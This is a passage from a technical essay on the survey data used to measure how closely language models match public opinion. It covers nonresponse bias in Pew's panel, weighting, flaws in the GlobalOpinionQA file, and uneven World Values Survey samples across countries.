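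### What a 3% response rate could hide

Give each adult $i$ a *response propensity* $\rho_i$, the chance that this person passes through every stage and answers. Let $y_i$ equal 1 if the person holds a certain opinion and 0 otherwise. In a large sample, the unweighted share of respondents with the opinion is about $\sum\rho_i y_i/\sum\rho_i$. Subtracting the true share $\bar y$ leaves the nonresponse bias:

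$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{\sum_i\rho_i y_i}{\sum_i\rho_i}-\bar y=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\rho,y)}{\bar\rho}.$$

The covariance is positive if people with the opinion are more likely to respond than others. Suppose half the public has the opinion, and 3.3% of them respond compared with 2.7% of everyone else. The covariance is $0.5\times0.5\times(0.033-0.027)=0.0015$. Dividing this by the mean propensity of 0.03 gives a bias of 0.05, so the survey shows 55% instead of 50%.

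The same difference of 0.6 points around a mean response rate of 30% would cause a bias of only half a point. But rates of 33% and 27% would bring the bias back to 5 points. The bias depends on the ratio between the two response rates, so a higher overall rate reduces it only if that ratio moves closer to 1.

With a 3% response rate, a survey puts almost no limit on what the true share could be unless we assume something about the people who did not answer. If half the respondents hold an opinion, they represent 1.5% of the public. The true share could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of the other 97% share the opinion, to 98.5%, if all of them do. The correct Wasserstein score for a model that also answered 50% could therefore be anywhere from 0.515 to 1. Someone who mistook the survey-level 87% for the full response rate would calculate a range of 43.5% to 56.5% and trust the reference far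 too much.

Nobody believes the extremes, but ruling them out requires an assumption. Weighting relies on the assumption that respondents hold the same opinions, on average, as nonrespondents with the same weighting characteristics. The covariance in the formula must then be zero among people who share those characteristics.

Peter Enns and Joey Marshall argue that this assumption often fails. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both probability and opt-in surveys. In their example, people with little education rarely respond, and those who do are unusually interested in politics. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall 2026) concludes that weighting by education would increase the overestimate of political interest. That happens only if the less educated people who respond are more interested than the more educated people who respond. Suppose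 that graduates make up half the public but 80% of the sample, and that 60% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates are interested, which makes 45% overall. If the graduates in the sample are typical but 50% of its non-graduates are interested, weighting improves the estimate from 58% to 55%. If 70% of its non-graduates are interested, weighting worsens the estimate from 62% to 65%.

A more useful question than how bad the bias could be is how strong it would have to be to overturn a finding. Let $s$ be the survey's share for an answer and $\theta$ the true share. If people who would give that answer are $k$ times as likely to respond as everyone else, then

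$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The last column of the table shows what the ratio between the two sides' response rates would have to be for the twins to be right and the survey wrong.

| Answer | People | Twins | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the country's direction | 69% | 70% | 1.05 |
| Approve of Trump's performance (April) | 34% | 46% | 1.7 |
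| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38% | 17% | 3 |
| Have heard a lot about data centers | 25% | 3% | about 11 |
| China benefits more from trade | 42% | 98% | about 70 |

A 5% difference in willingness to respond could create or erase the one-point gap on the country's direction. No believable pattern of nonresponse could explain the gap between the twins and the panel on trade. A ratio of 1.7 for Trump's approval is less plausible than it may sound, because the weights already match the panel to the 2024 vote and to party affiliation. The difference would have to arise among people of the same party who voted the same way, and it would have to be larger than 1.7 because opinions within such groups are lopsided.

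### Evidence that the weights work, and where they fail

Researchers can test weights on questions with known answers. In summer 2021, Mercer and Lau surveyed nearly 30,000 adults through three probability panels, including Pew's, and three opt-in sources. They weighted all six samples in the same way and compared them with 28 benchmarks from government data on matters such as voting, health and employment. The average absolute error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The response rate alone guarantees little, so an error of 2.6 points is good evidence that weighting corrects most of the error from nonresponse, at least for facts, which have benchmarks that opinions lack.

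All three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though the weights included voter registration and volunteering. Pew Research Center now matches its panel to a University of Florida estimate of 2024 turnout and to the official vote shares. That should remove most of the error in turnout, but turnout can then no longer be used to test the panel. Voters who join a panel may still be more engaged than other voters.

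Some of the targets are also survey estimates. Pew takes its figures for party and religion from a separate yearly survey by mail, web and telephone. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* (2026) gives a response rate of 30% for the latest edition, ten times the panel's cumulative rate. Pew's correction for party still assumes that the people who did not answer this survey resemble those who did.

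If Pew's opinion figures were off by 2.6 points on average, as its factual figures were, the twins' average distance from the public's true opinions would be between 9.8 and 15 points. The conclusion about the twins would stay the same, but the ranking of the two models is less secure. In January the Claude twins differed from the panel by 11.4 points and the GPT-5.1 twins by 13.3, and errors of 2.6 points in the reference could in principle reverse that order.

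Evidence on whether higher response rates reduce bias is thin, and much of it comes from elections. Enns and Marshall cite work by Tyler and colleagues showing that Trump supporters were less likely to respond even to the 2020 American National Election Study, a probability survey with a response rate of 36.7%. They also cite an analysis of 355 pre-election surveys from 2020, in which all 81 probability samples overestimated Biden's share of the vote. The pre-election result is hard to interpret, because these polls can also be wrong when people change their minds or the pollster misjudges who will vote. Still, a survey with a 37% response rate had a political bias, while panels with rates of a few percent came within 2.6 points on most ordinary facts. This fits the formula, in which the ratio of response rates matters more than their level.

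Simulations allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows the truth. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, studied a correction for a survey with a complete list of everyone invited. For each of the $M$ people on the list, they had background characteristics and a language model's predicted answer. With equal base weights, their estimate of the average opinion is

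$$\hat\theta=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\hat\mu_i+\frac{R_i}{\hat\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat\mu_i)\right],$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if person $i$ responded and 0 otherwise, $Y_i$ is the person's answer, $\hat\mu_i$ is a statistical prediction of that answer and $\hat\pi_i$ is the estimated chance of a response. The formula starts with a prediction for everyone, then uses the real answers to correct it, with extra weight for people who seemed unlikely to respond.

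When response depended only on known characteristics, Tigre and Souto found that the bias stayed below 0.03 as long as either the predictions or the estimated chances of responding were right. When response depended on the answer itself, the bias was about 0.23 whatever models they used, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. They then took real respondents to the 2016 election study, who had rated the two parties from 0 to 100, and hid some of their answers. The errors were less than 0.03 points when they hid answers according to known characteristics, but 5.3 points for the Democratic Party and 5.7 for the Republican Party when they hid answers according to the ratings themselves. They chose how strongly response would depend on the ratings, so these figures do not estimate the bias in any actual survey. But the failure matters for Pew's panel, because a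 language model's guesses about nonrespondents could not replace their missing answers there either.

### Probability panels or opt-in samples

If even a probability panel depends on its weighting model, researchers may question whether random selection is still worth paying for. Enns and Marshall put the response rates of the most rigorous probability surveys at 1.6% to 3.4%, and argue that the type of sample is therefore no longer a reliable sign of quality. They would instead judge a survey organisation by how it limits nonrandom nonresponse and how its earlier surveys compared with known benchmarks. Their employer would gain if clients stopped treating opt-in samples as inferior, and Pew also has a stake because its research depends on a probability panel.

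Enns and Marshall object that Mercer and Lau tested poor opt-in samples, because two of the three used marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources and all three filled simple demographic quotas. This objection does limit what the study shows about the best opt-in surveys. However, the quotas were not the only correction, since Mercer and Lau also applied Pew's full weighting to the opt-in samples. Enns and Marshall also consider older comparisons outdated because telephone response rates were higher then. Yet they report that the probability internet sample in the latest of those comparisons, from 2012, had a response rate of just 2%.

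Opt-in surveys also attract *bogus respondents*, who answer without reading in order to collect rewards. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, surveyed 11,114 people from an online marketplace just after the 2024 election. Of these, 18% failed at least one of four trap questions, for instance by claiming to have visited the International Space Station. Many of those who failed said they were young or Hispanic, probably falsely. When asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay, 42% of the supposed 18- to 29-year-olds chose "not allowed" when it was listed first, and 27% when it was listed second. Reversing the two options could therefore change a model's score against young adults by 0.15.

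Mercer tried three ways to remove bogus respondents. Trap questions and a commercial screening service improved the data somewhat. Matching people to voter records made the data slightly worse, because many honest respondents refused to give their names. Before screening, the survey showed Trump and Harris tied at 48%, close to the true result. After screening, Harris led by 3 to 7 points. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones, who seem to name whoever won, had hidden the error. A survey can therefore match an election result by luck, which weakens the case for using election results to test survey quality.

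AI could make the problem worse. Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five automated accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys but about $22 from Pew's own panel, which allows one account per member and sends fewer than two surveys a month. If such accounts became common, researchers using an opt-in survey as the reference would partly be comparing language models with themselves. Enns and Marshall reply that recent research found such fraud to be extremely rare in high-quality opt-in surveys. Mercer found probable AI text in only 1% of the written answers, though some subtler cases may have gone undetected.

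For a reference survey of US adults, the evidence favors a probability panel over an opt-in marketplace sample, especially for estimates about demographic groups. On the benchmarks, the average error for Hispanic adults was 3.6 points in the probability panels and 10.8 in the opt-in samples. An opt-in survey that has been accurate on several benchmarks might do as well as a panel, but the researcher would need to see evidence of that accuracy before choosing it.

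Election results are a reference that does not depend on who agrees to take a survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated data with the results of 14 races. The simulations missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root mean square error), and same-day polling averages missed it by 6.4. Moving one point of the vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, so these errors amount to roughly 4 and 3 points of a candidate's share. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a reason to want this result. Even so, its simulations came much closer to the polls than Pew's twins came to the panel. Vote choice is probably easier to simulate than opinions on trade or data centers, because past elections and published polls already indicate the likely answer.

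## GlobalOpinionQA: two cross-national surveys pooled without weights

OpinionQA and Pew's digital twins both use Americans as the standard. To compare a model with people elsewhere, researchers need surveys that ask the same questions in many countries. In June 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA from two such surveys. They took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an academic project that studies how beliefs differ between countries and change over time.

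Pew mostly asks about current affairs, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union or how well Prime Minister Naoto Kan responded to Japan's 2011 earthquake. The World Values Survey covers attitudes that usually change more slowly, including views on family, trust and tolerance.

Durmus and colleagues gave every question the same weight, so the larger survey dominates the result. Over the whole dataset, a model's score is

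$$S=\frac{2203}{2556}\,S_{\text{Pew}}+\frac{353}{2556}\,S_{\text{WVS}}\approx 0.86\,S_{\text{Pew}}+0.14\,S_{\text{WVS}}.$$

The score on the values survey would have to change by about 0.07 to move the total by 0.01. Durmus and colleagues also had a language model sort the questions into 17 topics. Most questions fell under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries", so the "global opinions" in the dataset's name are mainly about politics and foreign affairs.

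The mix matters if models match one survey better than the other. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested 15 newer models on 38 questions from OpinionQA and 40 from the World Values Survey. For the most powerful model from each of five families, the average Wasserstein scores with one way of asking were 0.752 on OpinionQA and 0.544 on the World Values Survey. If Pew's international questions behaved like its American ones, weighting the surveys by their number of questions in GlobalOpinionQA would give 0.72, and weighting them equally would give 0.65. Neither figure is the correct one, but researchers can avoid the choice by reporting the two surveys separately.

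### How Pew surveys other countries

Pew's staff choose the topics and countries for each project, according to Pew Research Center's *International Surveys* (2021). They usually hire a coordinating firm, which finds local research companies to do the interviews. Gallup directed Pew's spring 2019 survey with Abt Associates and its spring 2026 survey with Langer Research Associates.

Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design* describes how Pew samples adults who do not live in institutions, usually aiming for at least 1,000 interviews per country. About two-thirds of its international polls have been face-to-face. For these, Pew randomly selects large areas, then smaller areas within them, down to city blocks or villages. Interviewers visit addresses from a register, or walk a route and stop at, say, every fifth home. They randomly choose one adult in each household and usually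 make up to three attempts to interview that person. In North America, Western Europe and a few other places, such as Japan, Pew has generally dialled random telephone numbers. It used only the telephone during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it does not use opt-in panels abroad.

These differences can affect comparisons between countries. Pew now surveys Americans and Australians through panels whose members can answer without an interviewer, while people in most other countries still talk to one. If people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer, a model that also gives socially acceptable answers will look closer to the countries where Pew uses interviewers.

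Pew weights the data to correct for unequal chances of selection and to match official statistics on characteristics such as gender, age and education. For the American Trends Panel, it also adjusts for party, religion and past votes. The cross-national samples are less precise than simple random samples of the same size, because they are clustered and neighbours tend to resemble each other. If clustering and weighting halve the effective sample size from 1,000 to 500, the margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 4.4.

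### What the 2023 model answered

Durmus and colleagues asked one Anthropic model the questions in three ways and used the Jensen-Shannon score to compare its answers with each country's. The model's training text was mostly English, and most of the people who rated its replies were North Americans.

When asked the questions as written, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Shuffling the answer options left the main conclusions largely unchanged.

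They then asked the model how someone from each of six countries would answer. Its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes overshot. For example, when asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and 42.1% called it acceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

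Finally, they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model's answers in Russian were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Bad translation probably doesn't explain this, because native speakers rated samples of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5.

### Counts in the formula, percentages in the file

For country $c$, question $q$ and answer option $o$, Durmus and colleagues define the reference distribution as

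$$P_c(o\mid q)=\frac{n_{o,c\mid q}}{n_{c\mid q}},$$

where $n_{c\mid q}$ is the number of people in the country who answered the question and $n_{o,c\mid q}$ is the number who chose the option. This is a head count. Unlike the formula for OpinionQA, it has no survey weight.

An unweighted count of respondents would be a poor estimate of opinion in many of these countries. Once an interviewer has picked a household, an adult who lives alone is certain to be selected, while someone who lives with four other adults has a one-in-five chance. Without weights, people in large households would be underrepresented.

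Durmus and colleagues seem to have taken the Pew results in their released dataset, *llm global opinions*, from the whole-number percentages that Pew publishes rather than by counting individual responses. On Germany's influence in the European Union, the German shares are 0.1313, 0.3030, 0.5252 and 0.0404, which are 13, 30, 52 and 4 divided by 99. The Belgian shares are exactly 0.21, 0.07, 0.69 and 0.03. Raw counts from about 1,000 people would hardly ever produce such neat fractions in country after country. Durmus and colleagues probably rescaled the published percentages to sum to 1 where rounding had left a total of 99 or 101.

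Pew weights its international data, so the Pew shares are almost certainly weighted within each country, whatever the formula implies. It is less clear whether the World Values Survey shares are weighted. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) describes all the figures as percentages of respondents and does not mention weights. A researcher could find out by using the World Values Survey's respondent data to calculate the shares for a few questions with and without weights, then checking which version matches the released file.

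Rounding usually does little harm, but the Jensen-Shannon score is sensitive to shares near zero. Suppose a question has two options, 0.4% of people choose the first, and the published table rounds this to 0%. A model that gives the first option a probability of 0.4% matches the public perfectly but scores only 0.955 against the rounded reference. Its Wasserstein score would be 0.996.

### Each country has its own questions

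Pew does not ask every question in every country. It asked only Swedes to rate Sweden's Moderate Party, and only Kenyans whether they had heard that Barack Obama's father was Kenyan. Because $P_c$ is defined only for questions that people in country $c$ answered, each country's score averages over a different set of questions.

This can create differences between countries that have nothing to do with how well the model matches their people. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on economic questions and 0.6 on religious ones in each of two countries.

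| | Economic questions | Religious questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76 |
| Country B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 |

The model seems to represent country A better, even though it fits both countries equally well on each topic. Pooling the two surveys has the same effect. A country that took part only in the World Values Survey gets a score based entirely on questions about values, while the score of a country that Pew surveys every year depends mostly on Pew's questions.

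One remedy is to compare two countries only on questions that people in both answered. This is the cleanest comparison, but it may leave few questions for countries that Pew rarely surveys. Another remedy is to average the scores within each topic and then weight the topics the same way for every country. With equal weights for the two topics, both countries in the example score 0.70. This second method keeps more of the data, but it assumes that one country's economic questions are about as hard to match as the other's.

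This problem could affect Durmus and colleagues' ranking of countries more than their findings about changing the prompt or its language. Russia's scores before and after those changes came from the same questions, so the mix of questions cannot explain the difference. In the ranking, small differences between countries could come from the mix alone, though the United States may well score higher than Russia on shared questions too, as it does on whether democracy or a strong economy matters more.

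The same question can refer to different things in different countries. Pew asked people in dozens of countries how satisfied they were with the way democracy was working in "our country". Respondents judged their own countries, but the model received the question with no country attached. A model that always chose "somewhat satisfied" would score 0.45 against Sweden and 0.26 against Tunisia. That difference reflects how people see the two governments more than whose values the model shares. Questions about a principle, such as whether divorce is morally acceptable, do not have this problem.

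*llm global opinions* also omits the year of each survey. Each row has only the question, the shares by country, the answer options and the name of the survey. One question is about joining a "possible war with Iraq" to end Saddam Hussein's rule, so people must have answered it before the invasion of March 2003. Among Americans who took a side, 66% were in favour. A model may oppose the war only because its training data describes how it turned out. Another question is whether China will replace the United States as the leading superpower in the next 10 years, and the answer depends on when the 10 years begin.

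Some countries also appear more than once, because Pew's samples in a few places did not cover the whole country and the file lists these "non-national" samples separately. In Nigeria's national sample, 56% said that being able to criticise the government openly described their country very or somewhat well, compared with 42% in the non-national sample. The two samples may come from different years, so differences in coverage may not explain the gap. A researcher still has to choose which sample represents Nigeria, and one that covers only part of the country could be a poor substitute for a national sample on questions about daily life or politics.

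### Options that nobody read out

Some of the answers in the file were not offered to respondents. Labels such as "(VOL)", for "volunteered", and "(DO NOT READ)" mark answers that interviewers recorded only if a respondent brought them up. One example is "depends on the situation" in Pew's questions on the morality of alcohol and divorce. Only 4% of Americans volunteered it for alcohol and 6% for divorce.

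The model's prompt listed the same answer as an ordinary option. On a similar question, about sex between unmarried adults, Durmus and colleagues report that the model gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3% and "morally unacceptable" 0.8%. Many people might also have chosen "depends" if an interviewer had offered it, so part of the gap between the model and the public comes from how the question was presented. Removing the option and rescaling the rest would raise the model's share for "unacceptable" to only 2.4%, compared with about 31% of Americans. The model's answers were therefore more permissive than the public's on either version, but its score depends on which version the researcher uses.

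"Don't know" answers pose a similar problem. Some questions in *llm global opinions* include the option "DK/Refused" and others do not. When asked about their confidence in Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, 67% of Ukrainians gave no substantive answer, and the file keeps them in the total. When asked about the American operation that killed Osama bin Laden, 10% of Pakistanis approved and 63% disapproved. The file leaves out the other 27%, which raises the shares to 14% and 86%.

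The treatment of non-substantive answers can differ even within a question. On air pollution, one Indian sample has 13% under "DK/Refused" and an older one has none, because someone removed the missing 4 percentage points and rescaled the rest. Among people who took a position, answers were nearly the same in both samples, with about half calling pollution a very big problem. But the similarity score between the two distributions is only 0.74 before the remaining non-substantive answers are removed from both, and 0.97 after.

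A few rows contain mistakes. Pew often asks which of two statements comes closer to the respondent's view, and the file combines several such pairs under a question about terrorism. The Australian entry in that row contains answers about the coronavirus and international compromise, with zeros for both statements about terrorism. A model that chose only between the two statements about terrorism would therefore score 0 against Australia. In another row, about China, the same two positions appear twice in slightly different words. Filipinos' answers are recorded under one wording and Vietnamese answers under the other, so the two publics seem to disagree completely. A handful of rows like these would barely change an average over 2,556 questions, but they could matter in a study that uses a small selection, so anyone who reuses the file should look for them first.

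### One distribution for a whole country

Durmus and colleagues call averaging people's answers within a country a simplifying assumption. They acknowledge that the average hides much disagreement, and that it is unclear what a model should do when a country's people disagree.

The average keeps some of the disagreement, because the reference distribution includes minority answers, but it doesn't show which groups hold which views. Suppose 90% of people in the north of a country support a policy, 10% in the south do, and the two regions have equal populations. The national reference is 50%. A model that also answers 50% gets a perfect score for the country, but only 0.62 against either region. Santurkar and colleagues calculated scores for regions, religions and age groups among Americans, but nobody can do this with the released file because it contains no information about individual respondents.

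Kambhatla and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including GlobalOpinionQA, for assuming that each group has a single majority answer. This seems unfair to GlobalOpinionQA, since its formula for $P_c$ keeps the share of every option. Their approach does address some of the other problems, however. They went back to the World Values Survey itself, calculated separate distributions for demographic groups, and replaced the Jensen-Shannon score with the Wasserstein score, which takes the order of the answers into account.

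They also took two questions from each of the survey's categories, which prevents the categories with the most questions from dominating the average. This makes the test much smaller, with 40 World Values Survey questions instead of the 353 in GlobalOpinionQA, so the result depends more on which two questions represent each category. They describe their reference distributions as relative frequencies, the same kind of head count used in the formula of Durmus and colleagues. Researchers who work directly from respondents' data, rather than from a published table, have to apply any weights themselves.

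## The World Values Survey: uneven samples across countries

Kambhatla and colleagues took some of their human answers directly from the World Values Survey, as did several other research groups. The respondents' data are free for non-commercial use, and people in Iraq, Bolivia and Germany answer largely the same questions. But each country has its own survey team, and the samples differ in quality.

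### The rules for wave 7

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, and the data file released in 2022 covers 64 countries and territories. In each, the target population is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household there for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. National teams must draw a probability sample, and a scientific committee reviews the design before fieldwork starts.

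Teams must also translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so a researcher can ask a model a question in the same words that respondents heard. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* used these translations in eight languages, and asking in a country's own language brought models closer to that country's answers in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Durmus and colleagues found no such benefit in 2023, but they tested only one model, and newer models may be better at other languages.

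Most interviews take place face to face, with a stranger in the respondent's home. Canada and the Netherlands used web questionnaires, and the United States combined the web with the telephone. Pew's international polls also mix in-person and online responses.

The minimum sample is an effective 1,200 for countries with more than 2 million people, 1,000 for smaller ones, and 1,500 for large and diverse countries such as China and Russia. According to the World Values Survey, only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned for less. The actual numbers of interviews suggest that many more fell short. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, list the number of respondents in 59 countries, and 15 of these countries have exactly 1,200. For 1,200 interviews to be worth 1,200, clustering and weighting would have to cost nothing. Interviewers often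 visit ten or twelve homes in the same village. The usual formula for the loss from clustering is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of interviews per village and $\rho$ measures how alike the answers within a village are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' answers to 1 for identical. With 12 interviews per village and a modest $\rho$ of 0.05, 1,200 interviews are worth about 770. The team would need about 1,860 interviews to reach the minimum. Some teams seem to have treated the effective sample size as a number of interviews.

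### Myanmar and the Philippines

In Myanmar, interviewers worked from January to March 2020 in 11 of the country's 15 states and regions. The excluded areas held 9% of the population, according to the World Values Survey's *Wave 7* report on Myanmar. The team left them out because of fighting or because their populations were too small to justify the cost. It had planned to include Rakhine State, but because of the war there, it replaced the state with another region towards the end of fieldwork.

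Leaving out a region causes an error equal to the region's share of the population times the difference in opinion between it and the covered areas. If the excluded areas held 9% of the population, and 30% of people there trusted the army compared with 60% in the covered areas, the survey would overstate trust by $0.09\times 30=2.7$ points. The error is often smaller. In the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*, the only excluded region is Jeju Island, which has less than 1% of the population, so the same difference in opinion would cause an error of at most 0.3 points.

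Lebanon's sample is more like Myanmar's. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon* describes a database with 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. The gaps were in Beirut's southern suburbs and the former security belt in the south. Hezbollah, the Shia party and armed movement, has strong support in both areas, so the missing households probably differ politically from the rest.

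The Myanmar team also used a gender quota. Interviewers gave odd-numbered questionnaires to men and even-numbered ones to women, so the sample is half male, while men are 48% of adults. When someone refused, or nobody answered after three attempts, the interviewer moved on to another household. The quota fixed the number of men and women, but the sample still includes only people who were at home and willing to take part.

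The national weights correct some of this. Each weight is the number of adults of one sex in the urban or rural part of a region, divided by the number of them interviewed. Urban Mandalay has 680,861 men, of whom 30 took part, so each respondent represents about 22,700 men. The weights range from about 14,700 to 44,200. They restore the balance of regions and sexes, but not of age or education.

Social Weather Stations, a polling institute, did all 1,200 interviews for the Philippine survey in one week of December 2019. According to its *World Values Survey 7* (2020), only 470 came from the households first drawn. The other 730 came from replacements, mostly because the person selected was away. Interviewers tried each person at most twice, so the data probably include too few people who are seldom at home. The response rate was 39% for men and 54% for women, and it ranged from 31% in Metro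 Manila to 59% in the Visayas, the central islands.

The published response rates are 71% for Myanmar and 45% for the Philippines, but the two teams calculated them differently. In the Philippines, Social Weather Stations left out homes where nobody answered the door, while the Myanmar team counted even households with no eligible adult. Counting every household except those known to be ineligible changes the rates to 79% and 38%, which widens the gap from 26 to 41 percentage points.

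### Missing questions, invented interviews and guarded answers

Survey teams did not ask every question in every country. The Myanmar team deleted several as too sensitive, with the agreement of the survey's secretariat. Jian and colleagues started with 257 questions and found that teams had asked only 161 of them in all 59 countries. Of those 161, only one was about corruption and none was about science and technology. Politics may explain some of the gaps on corruption, but it can't explain every gap, since few governments object to questions about science.

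Jian and colleagues compared countries only on shared questions, which avoids the problem in GlobalOpinionQA of different countries having different questions. However, a question omitted in one country is then dropped for the other 58. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues sorted 64 countries and territories by how well GPT-3.5 matched them. They needed a complete table of 47 questions, so they estimated the missing entries statistically from the rest. This keeps more questions, but if a country's government had discouraged a question, the estimate would rest partly on data from countries where people could answer it.

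Interviewers can also invent interviews to save time. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* describes the precautions taken there. About 300 interviewers worked under 80 managers, who checked 20% of the interviews by telephoning or revisiting people. The target was 1,800 respondents, or about six per interviewer. If every interview had a 20% chance of being checked, and checks never failed, managers would catch 20% of interviewers who invented one interview and 74% of those who invented all six.

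Country teams may remove suspect interviews before they release the data. In Serbia, where about two-thirds of the interviewers were undergraduates, the World Values Survey team reported 1,210 interviews. Jian and colleagues list 1,046, so about one in seven seems to have been dropped. This gap alone is not evidence of fabrication, because teams may also remove interviews for other reasons.

Guarded answers are harder to detect because the interview is genuine. Fieldwork in the Philippines took place during President Duterte's "war on drugs", in which police had killed more than 5,000 suspects by the official count. Social Weather Stations also describes criminal charges against Rappler, a news site critical of the government. Some people may have hesitated to criticise the police to a stranger who knew their address, though nobody knows how many. If so, a model that matched people's true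 views would score worse than one that matched their stated answers, as with social desirability bias in Pew's panel.

### Three weights, three answers for one region

The World Values Survey offers three kinds of weight. The first adjusts the sample within each country, as the Myanmar weights do. The second also rescales the weights so that every country has the same total, usually 1,000. The third makes each country's total proportional to its population. For a single country all three give the same result, because multiplying everyone's weight by the same number doesn't change percentages or averages. They can give very different results for a region.

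Let $R_c$ be the weighted share of people in country $c$ who support a policy. The pooled share is

$$R=\sum_c a_c R_c,\qquad \sum_c a_c=1,$$

where $a_c$ is how much the country counts. With only the national adjustment, $a_c$ is normally the country's share of all respondents. With the second weight it is 1 divided by the number of countries, and with the third it is the country's share of the region's population.

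Suppose country A has 200 million people, 1,000 respondents and 80% support, and country B has 5 million people, 2,000 respondents and 40% support. The table shows scores for two models, one that answers 55% and one that answers 80%.

| What counts equally | Pooled support | Score of the 55% model | Score of the 80% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 53% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Countries | 60% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
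| People | 79% | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The first model seems to represent the region better unless the researcher weights by population. The third row is the right one to use if the target population is the people of the region, and the second is right for a question about the typical country. It's hard to think of a question for which the first row would be right, since its figure depends on how many interviews each team did.

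Population weights make the result depend heavily on one national sample. Here, each respondent in country A represents 200,000 people and each in country B represents 2,500, so the effective sample size is only about 1,050, although 3,000 people took part. Any flaw in country A's survey affects the regional figure almost in full.

Real samples are just as uneven. Jian and colleagues list 2,067 respondents in Bolivia and 1,762 in Brazil, although Brazil has more than 15 times as many people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared models with pooled groups of Latin American and Middle Eastern respondents. It is one of the few papers to apply the survey's weights, but it describes them only as the "available survey weights". If these were the national weights, Bolivia counted for more than Brazil in the paper's Latin American reference.

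The same choice arises when averaging opinions across the whole world. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* treats the average human opinion as a possible ideal for models. If every country counts equally in that average, Andorra's roughly 80,000 people have as much influence as China's 1.4 billion.

### Studies that count heads

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* calculates each country's reference distribution from unweighted counts of the people who chose each option. Its 144 questions cover 66 countries and territories. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, scored 0.897 against the United States, 0.895 against Chile, 0.788 against Myanmar and 0.786 against Egypt.

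Leaving out the weights could matter in the Philippines. Interviewers surveyed 300 people in each of four areas, so Metro Manila made up a quarter of the sample but only about 13% of the population. If support for a policy were 60% in Manila and 40% everywhere else, the unweighted figure would be 45%, while the true figure would be about 42.5%. An error of this size changes a two-option score by at most 0.025. To close Egypt's gap with the United States, weights would have to shift Egypt's answers several times as far, and in the right direction on many questions. By contrast, the difference of 0.002 between the United States and Chile is too small to interpret.

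The study also compared models with earlier waves, using 75 questions common to waves 5, 6 and 7. Until 2012, the World Values Survey required only 1,000 interviews per country, so the latest wave should be slightly more precise. But the increase from 1,000 to 1,200 interviews would raise a perfect model's score by only about 0.001 on a two-option question. The larger samples therefore cannot explain much of the finding that models match recent opinion best.

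Jian and colleagues tested whether models simulate some countries better than others. They grouped each country's respondents by two characteristics at a time, such as women aged 25 to 44, and kept the 2,420 groups with more than 10 people. Nine open models answered 160 questions as a member of each group. Average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. Models were generally more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better governance, and less accurate for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

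The researchers' human figures are unweighted shares of the valid answers. Dividing people by sex and age partly replaces weighting, since an excess of women in the sample cannot distort the figure for women, but it doesn't correct an excess of people from the capital. The researchers also averaged over groups to get a country's accuracy, so a small group can count as much as a large one. They found the same main patterns in a second cross-national survey, the International Social Survey Programme. That makes it unlikely that faults peculiar to the World Values Survey produced the higher accuracy for rich countries, although both projects may have difficulty surveying the same countries.

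### Claude and the range of 90 countries

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, asked whether the written principles that Anthropic uses in training give its models the values of a particular culture. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, answered 55 World Values Survey questions five times each. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, the model fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. Its answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked 14th.

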